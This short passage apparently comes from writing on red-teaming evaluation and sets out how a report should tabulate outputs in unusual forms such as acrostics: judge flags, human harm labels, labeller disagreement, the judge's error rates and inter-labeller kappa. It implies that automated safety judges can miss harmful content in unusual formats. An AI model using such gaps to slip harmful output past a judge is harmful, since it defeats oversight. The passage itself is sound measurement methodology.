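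A useful report on unusual outputs would have a table with one row for each form of output. Each row would give the number of outputs, the number the judge flagged, and how many flagged and unflagged outputs people labelled. For each of those two groups, it would show how many outputs the labellers found harmful and how many they disagreed about. It would also give both of the judge's error rates and the kappa for agreement between the human labellers. Readers could then recalculate the success rate with a different weighting or count the disputed outputs differently. If the row for acrostics contains only three harmful examples, the report should give no error rate for acrostics.
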